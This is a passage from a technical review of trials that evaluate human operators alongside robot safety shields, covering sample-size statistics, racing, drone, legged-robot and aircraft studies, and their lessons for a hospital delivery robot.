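*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives this formula for students in seminar groups and puts most correlations between 0 and 0.2. Ten decisions by one porter may well be more alike than the results of ten students in a group, so 0.2 could be too low. With a correlation of 0.4, the limit would be 4.6%. Researchers can't estimate the correlation from a trial with no overrides, so they need a value from a pilot or should report the limit for several values.

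| People | Justified interventions each | Effective number (ρ = 0.2) | Upper limit if nobody overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 30 | 10 | 107 | 2.8% |
| 30 | 50 | 139 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 10 | 357 | 0.8% |
| 168 | 10 | 600 | 0.5% |

Longer sessions help little. With 30 people, the effective number of stops can't exceed 30/0.2 = 150, however many they face, so the limit can't fall below 2%. The last row shows the trial size needed to demonstrate a rate below 0.5%, the break-even point in the earlier collision example. Even then, one wrongful override among the 168 porters would raise the limit above 0.5%.

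Most trials are much smaller. *A Review of Personality in Human Robot Interactions* (2020) found a median of 36 participants across 84 studies, and *ViHaTeleop* (2026) tested a remote-control system with nine. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), one operator completed 12 rounds, deliberately moving a tool towards the wrong switch until the safety filter stopped it. This is a sensible check of the filter, but one person's results can't show how much operators differ.

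To compare two conditions, researchers have to choose the smallest difference worth detecting. For a fall in overrides from 20% to 10%, the number of independent interventions per condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9] / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the fall if it is real, at 80%. Multiplying by the design effect of 2.8 and dividing by ten interventions per person gives about 55 people per condition, or 110 in total for two separate groups.

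Having everyone use both versions can sharply reduce the number of participants needed, because each person serves as their own comparison. The design effect becomes 1 + ρ(m − 1) − ηm, where η is the correlation between one person's responses under the two versions. With each person facing ten justified stops per version, the trial needs 16 people if η is also 0.2, and 36 if η is 0.1. These reductions hold only if carry-over between the versions is small.

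A pilot can help researchers decide a trial's size, though the estimates vary widely. *Vid2Real HRI* (2024) used ratings of robot videos to estimate the size of future studies and got 22 people for one comparison and 6,902 for another. Researchers who skip this step may run a trial that is unlikely to succeed. In *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024), a power analysis after the experiments showed that a trial with 25 participants would clearly support one of the hypotheses only 41% of the time.

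Collisions are usually too rare to be the main outcome. In the earlier example, halving wrongful overrides from 8% to 4% reduced collisions from 0.84 to 0.45 per 1,000 encounters. Detecting that reduction by counting collisions would take about 66,000 encounters per condition, or nearly 800 hours of operation, even if the encounters were independent. Detecting the change in overrides would take about 550 independent justified interventions, which a simulator can stage.

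### Putting the operator back into the simulation

Researchers can use data from a trial to model the operator in a larger simulation, which can then estimate the collision rate. Hümmer and colleagues compared testing people in a laboratory with testing them in a browser for this purpose. They want to collect many people's decisions online, fit models of human behaviour to them and use the models to test robots virtually.

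For the delivery robot, a simple model might give the probability p that porter i releases a justified stop:

log(p / (1 − p)) = aᵢ + bk

Here k is the number of needless stops since the last justified one, aᵢ is the porter's own tendency to press release, and b sets how quickly needless stops reduce their caution. With illustrative values of −3.5 for aᵢ and 0.2 for b, p is 2.9% just after a justified stop and 18% after ten needless ones. The simulation draws a new aᵢ for each porter, because using one average value would miss the few porters who may cause most of the collisions. It keeps each porter's aᵢ fixed for the whole shift and runs millions of encounters.

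The simulation must also include the trial's uncertainty. If 30 people each face ten justified stops and nobody wrongly overrides one, the estimated rate of wrongful overrides is zero, but its upper limit is 2.8%. Suppose, as before, that the operator catches half of the shield's misses and that every wrongful override ends in a collision. There would then be 0.05 collisions per 1,000 encounters at an override rate of zero and 0.33 at a rate of 2.8%, compared with 0.10 for the shield alone. A trial of this size with no wrongful overrides would therefore not show whether the operator makes the robot safer or more dangerous.

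A fitted model also depends on the conditions of the trial. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* reports average takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across published cases, with large differences between drivers and situations, so times from one scenario may be badly wrong for another. Dallas and colleagues found that operators in a virtual building patrolled instead of sitting and watching as real operators would. A model fitted to data from such a trial will reproduce the wrong strategy.

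If designers later make the shield less sensitive, the number of needless stops will fall, and the simulation can account for that through k. It can't predict whether porters will also interpret each stop differently. A three-hour trial also provides no data on a porter's third month with the robot, when they may have discovered that approaching a trolley at an angle avoids the stop. Designers would have to look for such habits in the robot's service logs and refit the model.

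## Trials in which the operator drives and the shield corrects

An operator who is driving learns about the shield when the robot doesn't follow their wheel or joystick input. Researchers have tested this with people driving racing cars, flying drones and steering a walking robot. Their results show a fair amount about crashes and how drivers feel, but much less about overrides, because most of the drivers couldn't override the shield.

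### Two filters on one racing circuit

Oh and colleagues recruited 83 unpaid participants from their university. Each drove a simulated BMW racing car round the Silverstone circuit against a slower Mazda, which gave them a reason to overtake. Everyone drove unassisted for five minutes, then did a ten-minute session in one of three groups, then drove unassisted for another five minutes. In the ten-minute session, 29 people had a "human-centred" filter, 29 had a "last-resort" filter and 25 had no filter. The three groups had similar experience, averaging just above 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 means ordinary driving but no racing.

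Both filters start from a safety margin, which is the distance to the edge of the track or the nearest car, whichever is smaller. A neural network learned to estimate two quantities from it. V(x) is the smallest margin the car would have from state x onwards if it drove as safely as possible. Q(x, u) is the smallest margin it would have if it first took action u in state x and then drove as safely as possible.

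The last-resort filter is a switching shield. It passes the driver's command as long as V(x) is above zero, and at zero it substitutes the action with the highest Q. The human-centred filter is a correcting shield. At every step it chooses the action u that solves

minimise ‖u_human − u‖², subject to Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x)

where u_human is the driver's own combination of steering, throttle and brake. Oh and colleagues set γ to 0.7, so each action has to preserve at least 70% of the best available margin. The table shows what this means for some illustrative margins in metres.

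| Best available margin, V | Margin with the driver's command, Q | Last-resort filter | Human-centred filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.6 | passes the command | passes the command |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | passes the command | changes it until Q is at least 1.4 |
| 0 | −0.3 | substitutes the safest action | substitutes the safest action |

The filters do the same thing in the last row because only the safest action meets the constraint once V is zero. The human-centred filter starts only slightly earlier. The simulator's controls ran at 30 steps a second, so if the driver uses up the permitted 30% of the margin at every step, a 2 m margin shrinks to about 6 cm in a third of a second.

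The human-centred filter tries only 2,000 points on the straight line between the driver's action and the safest one, because a wider search with an imperfect network gave unsatisfactory safety results. A driver who only needs to brake may therefore also get unwanted steering if the safest action includes it. Because the network is imperfect, neither filter came with a safety proof, so the evidence that they work comes from the driving trials.

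Oh and colleagues chose the value of γ after trying the filter themselves. They then had a program drive for ten minutes at each of ten settings. Higher values made the ride smoother but changed the commands more, and 0.7 scored best on a measure that combined the two. People who built a filter know when to expect its corrections, so a hospital that copied this method should check the setting with porters before the main trial.

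### Fewer failures, and smaller but more frequent corrections

A failure in this trial meant leaving the track or hitting the other car. The table compares the group that had the human-centred filter with the other two groups during the middle session.

| Measure | Compared with no filter | Compared with the last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per minute | significantly fewer | fewer, not significant |
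| Collisions with the other car | fewer, not significant | fewer, not significant |
| Confidence in driving safely | significantly higher | higher, not significant |
| Feeling of control | lower, not significant | significantly higher |
| Smoothness, as rated by drivers | lower, not significant | significantly higher |
| Satisfaction | significantly higher | significantly higher |

The human-centred filter kept failures close to zero, mainly by keeping cars on the track. Its effect on collisions is less clear. During training, the network treated the other car as part of the environment rather than as an opponent that might try to cause a crash, because no filter could guard against deliberate crashes and still allow overtaking. Unassisted drivers often overtook too fast and slid off the track, which Oh and colleagues suspect led to an undercount of their collisions.

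They conclude that the human-centred filter is at least as robust as the last-resort one and doesn't compromise drivers' control compared with having no filter. The non-significant results don't establish either point. With groups of 29 and 25, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.76 standard deviations, so a moderate loss of control could easily have gone unnoticed. To support a claim of "no worse", researchers need to decide beforehand how much worse would be acceptable, then show that the confidence interval excludes anything worse than that.

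The human-centred filter was active for 30.3% of the driving time and the last-resort filter for 19.7%, but the human-centred filter changed the driver's input less, by 0.184 on average compared with 0.305. Drivers felt more in control with the human-centred filter even though it intervened more often, so an evaluator who only counted interventions would have ranked the two filters the wrong way round.

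How much less the human-centred filter changed the driver's input overall depends on whether the averages include moments when the filter was inactive, as the plots of input modification do. If they do, dividing each average by the share of time the filter was active gives a mean intervention size of 0.184/0.303 ≈ 0.61 for the human-centred filter and 0.305/0.197 ≈ 1.55 for the last-resort filter, and the human-centred filter changed about 40% less in total. If the averages cover only interventions, the totals are almost equal, at 0.303 × 0.184 ≈ 0.056 and 0.197 × 0.305 ≈ 0.060 per unit of time. In that case, drivers preferred about the same total correction made through smaller interventions. Researchers who report this measure should give both averages.

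The display may also have contributed to the difference. Whenever a filter intervened, arrows on the screen showed which way it was changing the steering or pedals, with longer arrows for larger changes. Drivers with the last-resort filter therefore felt larger corrections and saw longer arrows. The trial can't separate the two effects because it had no group that drove with a filter but without arrows.

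The car's recorded motion was significantly less jerky with the human-centred filter than with the last-resort one, and drivers agreed that the driving felt smoother. Oh and colleagues asked about smoothness instead of comfort because the drivers sat in a chair that didn't move and couldn't feel the car brake. A person riding in a powered wheelchair would feel the braking and might rate the same two filters differently.

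### A weak scale and an ambiguous lap time

Drivers with the last-resort filter also rated it significantly less predictable than the sham group rated its non-existent assistant. This fits the idea that abrupt corrections surprise people, but the predictability scale is poor. It averages ratings of two statements, one that the assistant's actions were predictable and one, scored in reverse, that they were sometimes surprising.

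Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently a set of questions captures the same thing, and researchers usually look for at least 0.7. The scales for control, smoothness and satisfaction all met that threshold, but predictability scored 0.175. For two questions with equal variance, alpha is 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between them, so 0.175 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.1. People who agreed that the assistant was predictable were hardly less likely to say that it surprised them. An operator can honestly give both answers, because a filter may behave as expected for nine minutes and then brake without warning. A better test would be to show the operator a scene and ask what the robot will do next.

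Drivers who never had a filter improved their average final lap time across the three sessions. Both filtered groups were fastest in the second session. In the third, when the filters were off, they slowed down and finished slightly behind the unfiltered group. The differences were not significant, and Oh and colleagues treat them only as a possible sign of over-reliance.

Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret. A failure puts the car back on the track at a standstill, so a slow lap can mean that the driver crashed. It can also mean that the driver sensibly slowed down, knowing the filter was gone, which would be good for safety. Comparing the groups' failures per minute in the third session would help distinguish these explanations. The equivalent measure for the delivery robot would be contacts with foam obstacles after the shield is turned off, reported alongside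 the operator's speed.

### Two drone studies that came earlier

Oh and colleagues describe their trial as the first systematic investigation of how human operators and safety filters interact. Two smaller drone studies are relevant to that claim.

Zhang, Yang and Khurshid (2019), in *Haptic Teleoperation of UAVs through Control Barrier Functions*, had 12 people fly a simulated drone along a hallway 2 m wide with four turns. Their filter calculated the safe command closest to the pilot's, as a correcting shield would, but the drone still obeyed the pilot. The joystick pushed the pilot's hand with a force

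F = K(u_safe − u_pilot)

where K sets the strength of the push. A pilot who gave a safe command felt nothing from the filter, and a pilot who gave an unsafe one felt a push towards the nearest safe alternative.

Each pilot made eight flights with this force, eight without it and eight with an older method that pushes the hand directly away from the most threatening obstacle. Of the 96 flights in each condition, 3 ended in a crash with the filter's force, 23 with no force and 25 with the older method. Force on the stick is therefore not enough by itself to prevent crashes. The older method pushed whenever the drone was near a wall, even if it was hovering safely, while the filter pushed only when the drone was approaching too fast. The two methods also pushed in different directions, and Zhang and colleagues say further work is needed to find out which difference mattered.

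This is a weak counter-example to the claim of being first, because nothing blocked or changed the pilot's command. The follow-up, *Haptic Feedback Improves Human-Robot Agreement and User Satisfaction in Shared-Autonomy Teleoperation* (Zhang, Tron and Khurshid, 2021), is a much better one because it gave the filter control in two of four conditions. Another group of 12 people flew a simulated drone through a forest of 45 tree-like obstacles, looking for four targets. Each person flew four times in each condition, and the researchers varied the order of the conditions.

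| Command sent to the drone | Force on the joystick | Flights that ended in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot's | none | 26 of 48 |
| The pilot's | push towards the safe command | 8 of 48 |
| The filter's | none | 0 of 48 |
| The filter's | push towards the safe command | 0 of 48 |

The study measured behaviour, workload and satisfaction with a filter that actually changed commands. That is a systematic investigation in the ordinary sense, so Oh and colleagues' broad claim to be first is wrong. Neither drone study contradicts their narrower claim about high-fidelity and highly dynamic driving. Their trial is also much larger than the drone studies and, unlike them, has a sham group and a session after the filter is removed.

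The zeros in the table are little evidence of how people respond, because the filter used the exact positions of the trees and an accurate model of the drone, which mathematically ruled out a serious crash for any command. The eight crashes with force alone are more informative. The joystick was pushing towards safety and the pilot could overpower it, so these flights are the closest the racing and drone trials come to recording wrongful overrides. However, the count combines pilots who resisted the push with pilots who followed it too late, and it omits those who resisted without crashing. Recording the force and the stick position could distinguish all three groups.

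When the filter was in charge, adding the force brought pilots' commands significantly closer to the filter's. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as better agreement between human and robot. But the force also moves the pilot's hand towards the safe command, so the gap could shrink even if the pilot understood nothing. Switching the force off for a few flights afterwards could test whether the commands stay close without it.

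The analysis also covered only successful flights, and its reported degrees of freedom imply that it included 10 of the 12 pilots. The other two may never have completed an unassisted flight. If so, the comparison left out the weakest pilots, who needed the filter most. Evaluators of a hospital robot could avoid this by also measuring agreement up to each crash.

Pilots ranked the combination of filter and force first on all five questions, including which condition made them most aware of their surroundings. Force alone came second for awareness, ahead of the filter alone. These rankings suggest that a shield that works silently may keep the drone safe while giving its pilot little information. However, the rankings are opinions given after the flights, and using a freeze probe to ask pilots where the nearest tree was would provide stronger evidence.

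### A walking robot that mixes two commands

The racing and drone trials both took place in simulation. *Teleoperator-Aware and Safety-Critical Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (Sambhus, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with a physical four-legged robot weighing 15 kg. Twelve people used a game controller to steer it past ten cylindrical obstacles in a laboratory of about 8 by 5 m. Each person made two trips with full manual control and two with help from a planner, in random order and without knowing which was which.

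The help works by mixing commands:

u = λu_planner + (1 − λ)u_operator

With λ set to 0.35, the operator supplies 65% of the robot's velocity command. When the operator gives no command, λ rises to 1 and the planner drives alone. Moving the stick therefore cuts the planner's share from 100% to 35% at once, and an operator who only means to nudge the robot may not realise how much control they have taken.

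The planner predicts the operator's command and tries to choose its own so that the mixture of the two keeps the robot at least 0.5 m from every obstacle. The robot then mixes in the operator's actual command, and the paper describes no later step that checks the result against the obstacles. The planner may also relax the 0.5 m rule, with a penalty, when it would otherwise find no solution. The system is therefore less strict than a shield that checks the final command.

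If each command is capped at 0.4 m/s and the planner commands full reverse while the operator pushes fully forward, the robot moves forward at 0.65 × 0.4 − 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.12 m/s. The operator can in effect override the planner by pushing, without pressing a button. At λ = 0.5 the two commands would cancel out, and Sambhus and colleagues report that this often happened when they tried it. At λ = 0.1 the operator had so much authority that obstacle avoidance became unreliable.

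All 48 trips reached their goal safely, 24 with help and 24 without, so the trial couldn't show that the help made the robot safer. With no failures in 24 trips, the upper limit on the failure rate in each condition would be about 12.5%, even if the trips were independent. Sambhus and colleagues plot one comparison in which the robot kept further from obstacles with help, though it still sometimes came within 0.5 m of them. They also mention occasional minor collisions caused by errors in the robot's position estimate after it had walked more than 6 m, but don't say how many happened while participants were driving.

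The task was probably too easy to reveal a benefit. Operators stood at the side of the room with a clear view of the robot and all the obstacles, and nobody failed even without help. In the 2021 drone study, by contrast, 26 of the 48 unassisted flights through the forest ended in a crash. An evaluator can check the difficulty in a pilot by having a few people do the task unassisted. If nobody fails, the trial needs either a harder course or a more sensitive outcome, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle on each trip.

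Participants noticed the planner's help and said it assisted them, but they found the robot easier to command without it. Sambhus and colleagues attribute this largely to participants not knowing which mode was active, which sometimes led them to work against the help. Some novices also drove the robot like a car and avoided turning on the spot, which the planner did not account for. Hiding the mode prevents knowledge of it from influencing participants' ratings, but a hospital would never hide it from its porters. A third group that knew when help was on would show how much of the conflict comes from combining the operator's commands with the planner's.

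### When two safe commands make an unsafe one

A more basic problem with mixing is that combining two safe choices can produce an unsafe one. Song, Du and colleagues (2025) call this the disagreement dilemma in *Robot Trajectron V2* and credit the point to earlier work by Trautman. Suppose the delivery robot is approaching a trolley and must pass at least 0.4 m from its centre. The planner aims to pass 0.5 m to the left and the operator 0.5 m to the right, both of which are safe. With λ = 0.35, the mixture aims 0.65 × 0.5 − 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.15 m to the right, and the robot hits the trolley.

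A shield that checks the final command would stop this robot, but the operator would see it brake in the middle of a good manoeuvre. Song and colleagues' controller instead considers several paths and favours those that fit the operator's recent commands. A further step with safety constraints then looks for a path without collisions. They tested the system with people using a keyboard and with monkeys steering through neural implants, and they report that it balanced safety, efficiency and agreement with the user. The monkey trials are a demanding test of whether the controller can cope with noisy commands, but they can't show whether a porter would understand why the robot went left.

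Song and colleagues also discuss earlier controllers that return control to the user when the user's command differs enough from the prediction. They object that a large difference could be noise, so it doesn't prove intent. In a shielded robot, such a threshold would also be a hidden override. A porter who found that pushing the stick all the way over bypassed the shield could do it every time.

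The 2025 joystick trial with intention prediction can't settle how much prediction helps people, because its manual drives always came first.

### Driving with a delayed picture

The drone pilots and racing drivers sat at simulators, and the walking robot's operators could see it directly. A porter driving the delivery robot from another floor would face delay in both directions, because the picture and the commands both take time to arrive.

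Suppose signals take 0.15 seconds to travel each way between the robot and the porter. The shield starts to brake from 1.5 m/s, and the porter sees this 0.15 seconds later. If the porter then needs half a second to ease off the stick, the new command reaches the robot 0.8 seconds after braking began. By then the robot has slowed to 0.7 m/s and is more than halfway through its 1.5-second stop. The log shows the porter pushing against the shield for those 0.8 seconds, even though the porter could not have complied sooner. Evaluators should therefore record when the porter saw the braking and when the porter moved the stick, as well as when the robot received the command.

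Running the shield at the porter's desk instead of on the robot would cause more unnecessary stops. On the robot, the shield can use current sensor readings. At the desk, it would check each command against a picture that is 0.15 seconds old, and the command would take effect another 0.15 seconds later. The robot covers 0.45 m in those 0.3 seconds, so a switching shield would have to intervene at a gap of 1.725 m instead of 1.275 m. Old information had a similar effect in Cano Córdoba's simulations.

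A status message may reach the porter before the video does. If "Stopped" appears after 0.05 seconds and the picture after 0.5 seconds, the porter sees an apparently empty corridor for nearly half a second and may decide that the stop was false. Designers could delay the message until the matching picture arrives. If force feedback arrives late, the operator feels a push that reflects a disagreement that may already be over. Zhang and colleagues saw no instability in their 2021 simulation but planned to change the controls to guarantee stability. A remote version of their system would need testing at several delays, first without a pilot and then with one.

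### Liking the help and being able to refuse it

The trials all show that a filter can prevent many crashes when people would otherwise crash often, but operators' opinions of the filters varied. Racing drivers were more satisfied with the human-centred filter than with none, and drone pilots rated every form of help above flying alone on most questions. The walking robot's operators found manual control easier, and participants in the BarrierIK trial, which used a robot arm, were split.

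This may be because people welcome correction when they are struggling and resent it when they are not. The trials differ in too many other ways to test this. But a hospital porter steering at walking pace down a familiar corridor is closer to the operators who guided the walking robot than to a novice on a racing circuit, so high satisfaction in a difficult simulator is weak evidence that porters will tolerate the same filter on an easy route. Researchers could test the explanation by having the same people drive down an empty corridor and a crowded one, and comparing their ratings of the shield.

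None of the racing, drone or walking-robot papers describes an off switch or release button for the driver. People could resist only by overpowering the joystick's push or by outweighing the planner when their commands were blended, and the researchers didn't count how often people resisted a correct intervention. The papers also don't describe any deliberate false interventions or misses. The drone filter was never wrong about a tree, so its pilots had no reason to stop trusting it. We can't predict from their high ratings how a porter would feel about a shield that repeatedly stops for reflections.

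The 2021 drone task would need only a few changes to fill this gap. The filter would still correct the pilot's commands, but the pilot could press a button to suspend it for two seconds. Some of the filter's interventions would be for trees that don't exist, and others would be for real trees just outside the camera's view. In both cases, the pilot would see the drone fail to fly through what looks like empty air. Pressing the button would be correct only if there were no tree, and the pilot would have to turn the camera to find out.

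## Trials in which the operator supervises a shielded robot

A supervising operator may go half an hour without touching the controls, so a trial has to measure what the operator knows about the robot as well as what the operator does. The experiments closest to supervising a shielded robot used a simulated aircraft with a shield. Trials with ground robots show more about when people step in and when they want the robot to ask for help, but those robots had no separate shield.

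### Four autopilots in one flight cabin

In *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues put people in a mock aircraft cabin at Georgia Tech with a projected view of the sea off San Diego. An autopilot flew the aircraft while the participant used a mouse and map display to find and identify ships. Flying within weapon range of an enemy ship damaged the aircraft. Thirty people finished the study, and the analysis covers 27 of them, 22 of whom had no flight experience.

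Participants could click on the map to send the aircraft somewhere. The autopilot had four behaviours.

| Behaviour | What the autopilot did | What a click on the map did |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | flew a fixed search pattern | sent the aircraft to that point at once |
| Collaborative | flew a fixed search pattern | made a request, which the autopilot could refuse |
| Collision Avoidance | flew the pattern and steered around enemy ships | sent the aircraft to that point by a safe route |
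| Search Optimization | suggested better patterns for the operator to accept or reject | sent the aircraft to that point |

Only Collision Avoidance had a shield. This correcting shield was designed to keep the aircraft out of every weapon range, and it drew the planned detour on the map. The operator's clicks also passed through the shield, so the trial could not record wrongful overrides.

Each participant tried all four behaviours at two task loads, in a counterbalanced order, which gave 216 trials. The low load had 10 ships moving at 5 knots, while the high load had 20 ships moving at 15 knots and a more complicated search pattern. After each trial, participants answered one question about what had happened. The share of correct answers fell from 0.79 at low load to 0.61 at high load. Participants found the high load more demanding and more frustrating.

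Frustration was highest with Collaborative, which had no shield. The autopilot announced that it couldn't comply but didn't say why, and participants named this lack of explanation as the main cause of their frustration. Yet they rated their performance highest with Collaborative, and at low load they answered more awareness questions correctly with it than with any other behaviour. These figures are evidence against Agbeyibor and colleagues' prediction that unexplained refusals would reduce awareness and self-rated performance, though they take the results as support for it.

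Collision Avoidance also changed what operators had asked for, but it caused much less frustration. Seeing the detour in advance and reaching the chosen point in the end may both have helped. If the delivery robot's shield can refuse a release, a trial could compare refusals with and without a reason on the screen.

### Less damage and possibly less awareness

The companion paper *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, compares Collision Avoidance with Waypoint, apparently using the same sessions. At low load, the aircraft took almost no damage with either behaviour. At high load, damage rose with Waypoint, and the shield prevented most of it, but missions took longer.

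Awareness did not differ between the two behaviours at low load. At high load, 70.3% of participants answered correctly with Waypoint but only 44.4% with the shield, consistent with 19 and 12 people out of 27. The questions differed between the two conditions, which weakens this evidence. At high load, one question in the Waypoint trials was how many red ships had appeared, while one in the shielded trials was which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships. These questions test different knowledge, and one may be harder.

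The sample is also small. Even if the questions had been identical and the answers independent, the 95% confidence interval for the drop would run from about 0 to 51 percentage points. The overall fall from 0.79 to 0.61 could partly reflect the questions too, since counting 20 fast ships is harder than counting 10 slow ones. A trial with porters should rotate the same questions through every condition and include some about the shield, such as whether it is currently changing the robot's course.

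Eye trackers showed that participants looked at the display just as much with the shield as without it. If the drop in awareness is real, they were looking at the map but taking in less of it. An evaluator who measured only where porters looked would miss this.

In the flight simulator, the shield sometimes failed at high load. When weapon ranges overlapped or ships closed in from several sides, no command could satisfy every constraint. The autopilot then flew on into the danger without warning, and the aircraft took damage unless the operator noticed and rerouted it. Cano Córdoba's car-park shield could in theory face a similar conflict between the constraints imposed by different pedestrians.

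Agbeyibor and colleagues treat this damage as an example of over-reliance, though they also suggest that operators may have had too much else to do. The paper reports at least five damage scores caused by failures, but not how many failures operators corrected in time, so we can't judge how well they were watching. Five damaging failures out of six would suggest that hardly anyone was watching, while five out of 50 would suggest that operators were doing well.

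The failures also complicate the claim that the shield made results more predictable. At high load, the interquartile range of a combined damage and time score fell from 0.163 to 0.057. The interquartile range covers the middle half of the results, so it leaves out rare failures, which matter most for safety. A trial should also report its worst results.

### A shield that responds to the operator's gaze

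In *Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions*, Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the time lost to shielding. They cite the 2024 companion paper, in which missions took up to 20% longer with a shield. In their own trial, with 21 people and stationary ships, the standard shield added far more time than that.

| Autopilot | Average mission time | Compared with no shield |
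|---|---|---|
| No shield | 229.2 s | |
| Standard shield | 367.4 s | 60% longer |
| Attention-tuned shield | 241.3 s | 5% longer |

Both shields almost eliminated damage. The attention-tuned shield uses the constraint dh/dt + γh ≥ 0, as the delivery robot's correcting shield does, but γ changes with the operator's gaze. It rises while the operator looks at the main display, which lets the aircraft approach danger faster, and falls while the operator looks elsewhere. γ ranges from 0.1 to 10 and changes by 0.5 each second in the published equation, so crossing that range takes about 20 seconds.

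At full speed, the delivery robot would start to slow 16 m from a trolley with γ at 0.1, and about 1.3 m from it with γ at 10.

The trial didn't include a shield with γ fixed at a high value. Such a shield might have saved as much time without an eye tracker, and in theory it would be just as safe, because the safety proof holds for any positive γ as long as a safe command exists. Without this comparison, the improvement can't be credited to the operator's attention.

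Jimenez Cortes and colleagues assume that someone looking at the display is attentive and has good situation awareness, which they did not measure. Participants in the companion paper looked at the display equally with and without the shield but may have understood less with it, which is a reason to doubt the assumption. A tired porter staring at the screen would make this kind of shield less cautious when it should be more cautious.

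The remaining damage occurred when participants changed the destination while the robot was flying at full speed along the edge of a weapon range, and the shield could not find a safe command. Simulated operators would reveal this weakness only if they were programmed to make such late changes. Jimenez Cortes and colleagues expect people to learn to avoid these changes with experience, and a longer trial could test this.

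### Attention, false alarms and misses

A loss of awareness among operators using the shield would fit older research on people who mostly monitor automation. Agbeyibor and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Endsley and Kiris in which full automation caused more problems than partial automation, which caused more than manual operation. Unlike an operator who is driving, a supervisor can stop watching where the robot is going and may face no consequences for hours.

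Giving people decisions to make may help them stay aware. In the first Georgia Tech paper, awareness at high load was best with Search Optimization, in which the operator had to approve or reject the autopilot's suggestions. The varying questions weaken this result too, and approving suggestions takes time. A hospital could test the idea by asking porters to confirm the robot's route at each junction, then checking whether they notice more or just press "yes" every time.

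How operators monitor the robot also depends on the type of error the shield makes. Human-factors researchers use "compliance" to mean acting on an alarm and "reliance" to mean assuming that all is well when there is no alarm. They usually predict that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance.

The two effects may interact. A porter who has seen 50 needless stops may decide that the sensors are poor and watch the camera more. The porter may instead conclude that such an oversensitive shield never misses anything, and watch less. These responses would have opposite effects on safety, but none of the supervision trials varied false alarms and misses separately.

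A trial could use four groups of porters to test how needless stops and misses affect compliance and reliance. In the main session, each group would face a different combination of either 10 or 50 needless stops and either zero or three misses. Every group would then take the same final test, in which the shield stops the robot for a child-sized dummy but fails to stop it for another obstacle. The porters' response to the stop would measure compliance, and their response to the missed obstacle would measure reliance.

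To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 70% in the share who catch the ignored obstacle, the calculation is

n = 7.84 × [0.4 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3] / (0.7 − 0.4)² ≈ 39

Each comparison combines two groups, so 20 people per group, or 80 in total, would be enough. A difference in wrongful releases would probably be smaller, so detecting it would take more people.

### When people step in and when robots should ask

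Some operators intervene before a robot needs them. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. The robot eventually got stuck or chose a poor route in each tunnel, and participants could intervene once by placing a waypoint on the map. The recording then stopped, and a simulator computed what the robot would have done next.

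The 11 novices intervened earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants. Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot standing still near a wall, while experienced participants gave it more time to recover on its own. After a novice's help, the robot explored no more area on average than it would have alone, and the difference was not significant. In one tunnel, it did better without human help. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of 10, novices averaged 7.0 and experienced participants 6.8, so an operator's confidence would be a poor guide to whether they should have intervened.

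The reported statistics treat the 108 interventions as independent, although each person contributed four. This makes the differences between experience groups look more certain than they are. The setup may also have prompted some of the early interventions, since people who know they have one chance to help will expect to need it. Even so, impatience is worth testing in porters, because on the delivery robot an early intervention could be a wrongful release.

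In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) tested a robot's requests for help with 20 people supervising a physical Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, as it explored outdoors. Participants also had to check objects that the robot had detected, so they couldn't watch it constantly. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order, one for each alert system. Most participants, especially the novices, preferred the robot to ask for help.

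The simple system sent a help request when the robot had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or had explored no new area in 10 seconds. The learned system, a neural network trained on 134 simulated missions, tended to send one when it predicted that the robot would make little progress alone and that a person could help.

| Measure | No alerts | Simple rule | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
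| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to successful help | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload out of 100 | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The larger area and lower workload are good evidence that well-chosen requests help. The success rate is harder to interpret because some of the improvement may come from longer gaps between alerts. An alert succeeded if the operator intervened and the robot explored new ground before the next alert. The robot had about 35 seconds on average to make progress when there were 17 alerts in ten minutes, and 56 seconds when there were 10.7.

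The measure would also be wrong for a hospital. If the delivery robot asks whether it can move and the porter correctly makes it wait for a child, the alert counts as a failure because the robot makes no progress. A hospital's measure should count a correct decision to wait as a success.

Fewer requests could make wrongful releases more likely. Suppose a robot makes 10 justified stops for people and 50 stops caused by reflections. If it waits ten seconds before asking the porter for help, half of the people may walk away, and the robot can continue without asking. The porter then receives 55 requests, and the justified share falls from 17% to 9%. The five justified requests that remain are for people who aren't moving out of the way. Designers who filter requests should therefore remeasure the wrongful release rate.

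A count of human takeovers can't detect this kind of change in the operator. In *AURA*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) tested a sidewalk robot on 16 routes totaling about 2.8 km. Operators could guide it by typing an instruction, drawing a path or giving a direction and speed. People controlled the robot for 1.73% of the time with AURA, compared with 9.74% to 16.9% with three other navigation systems.

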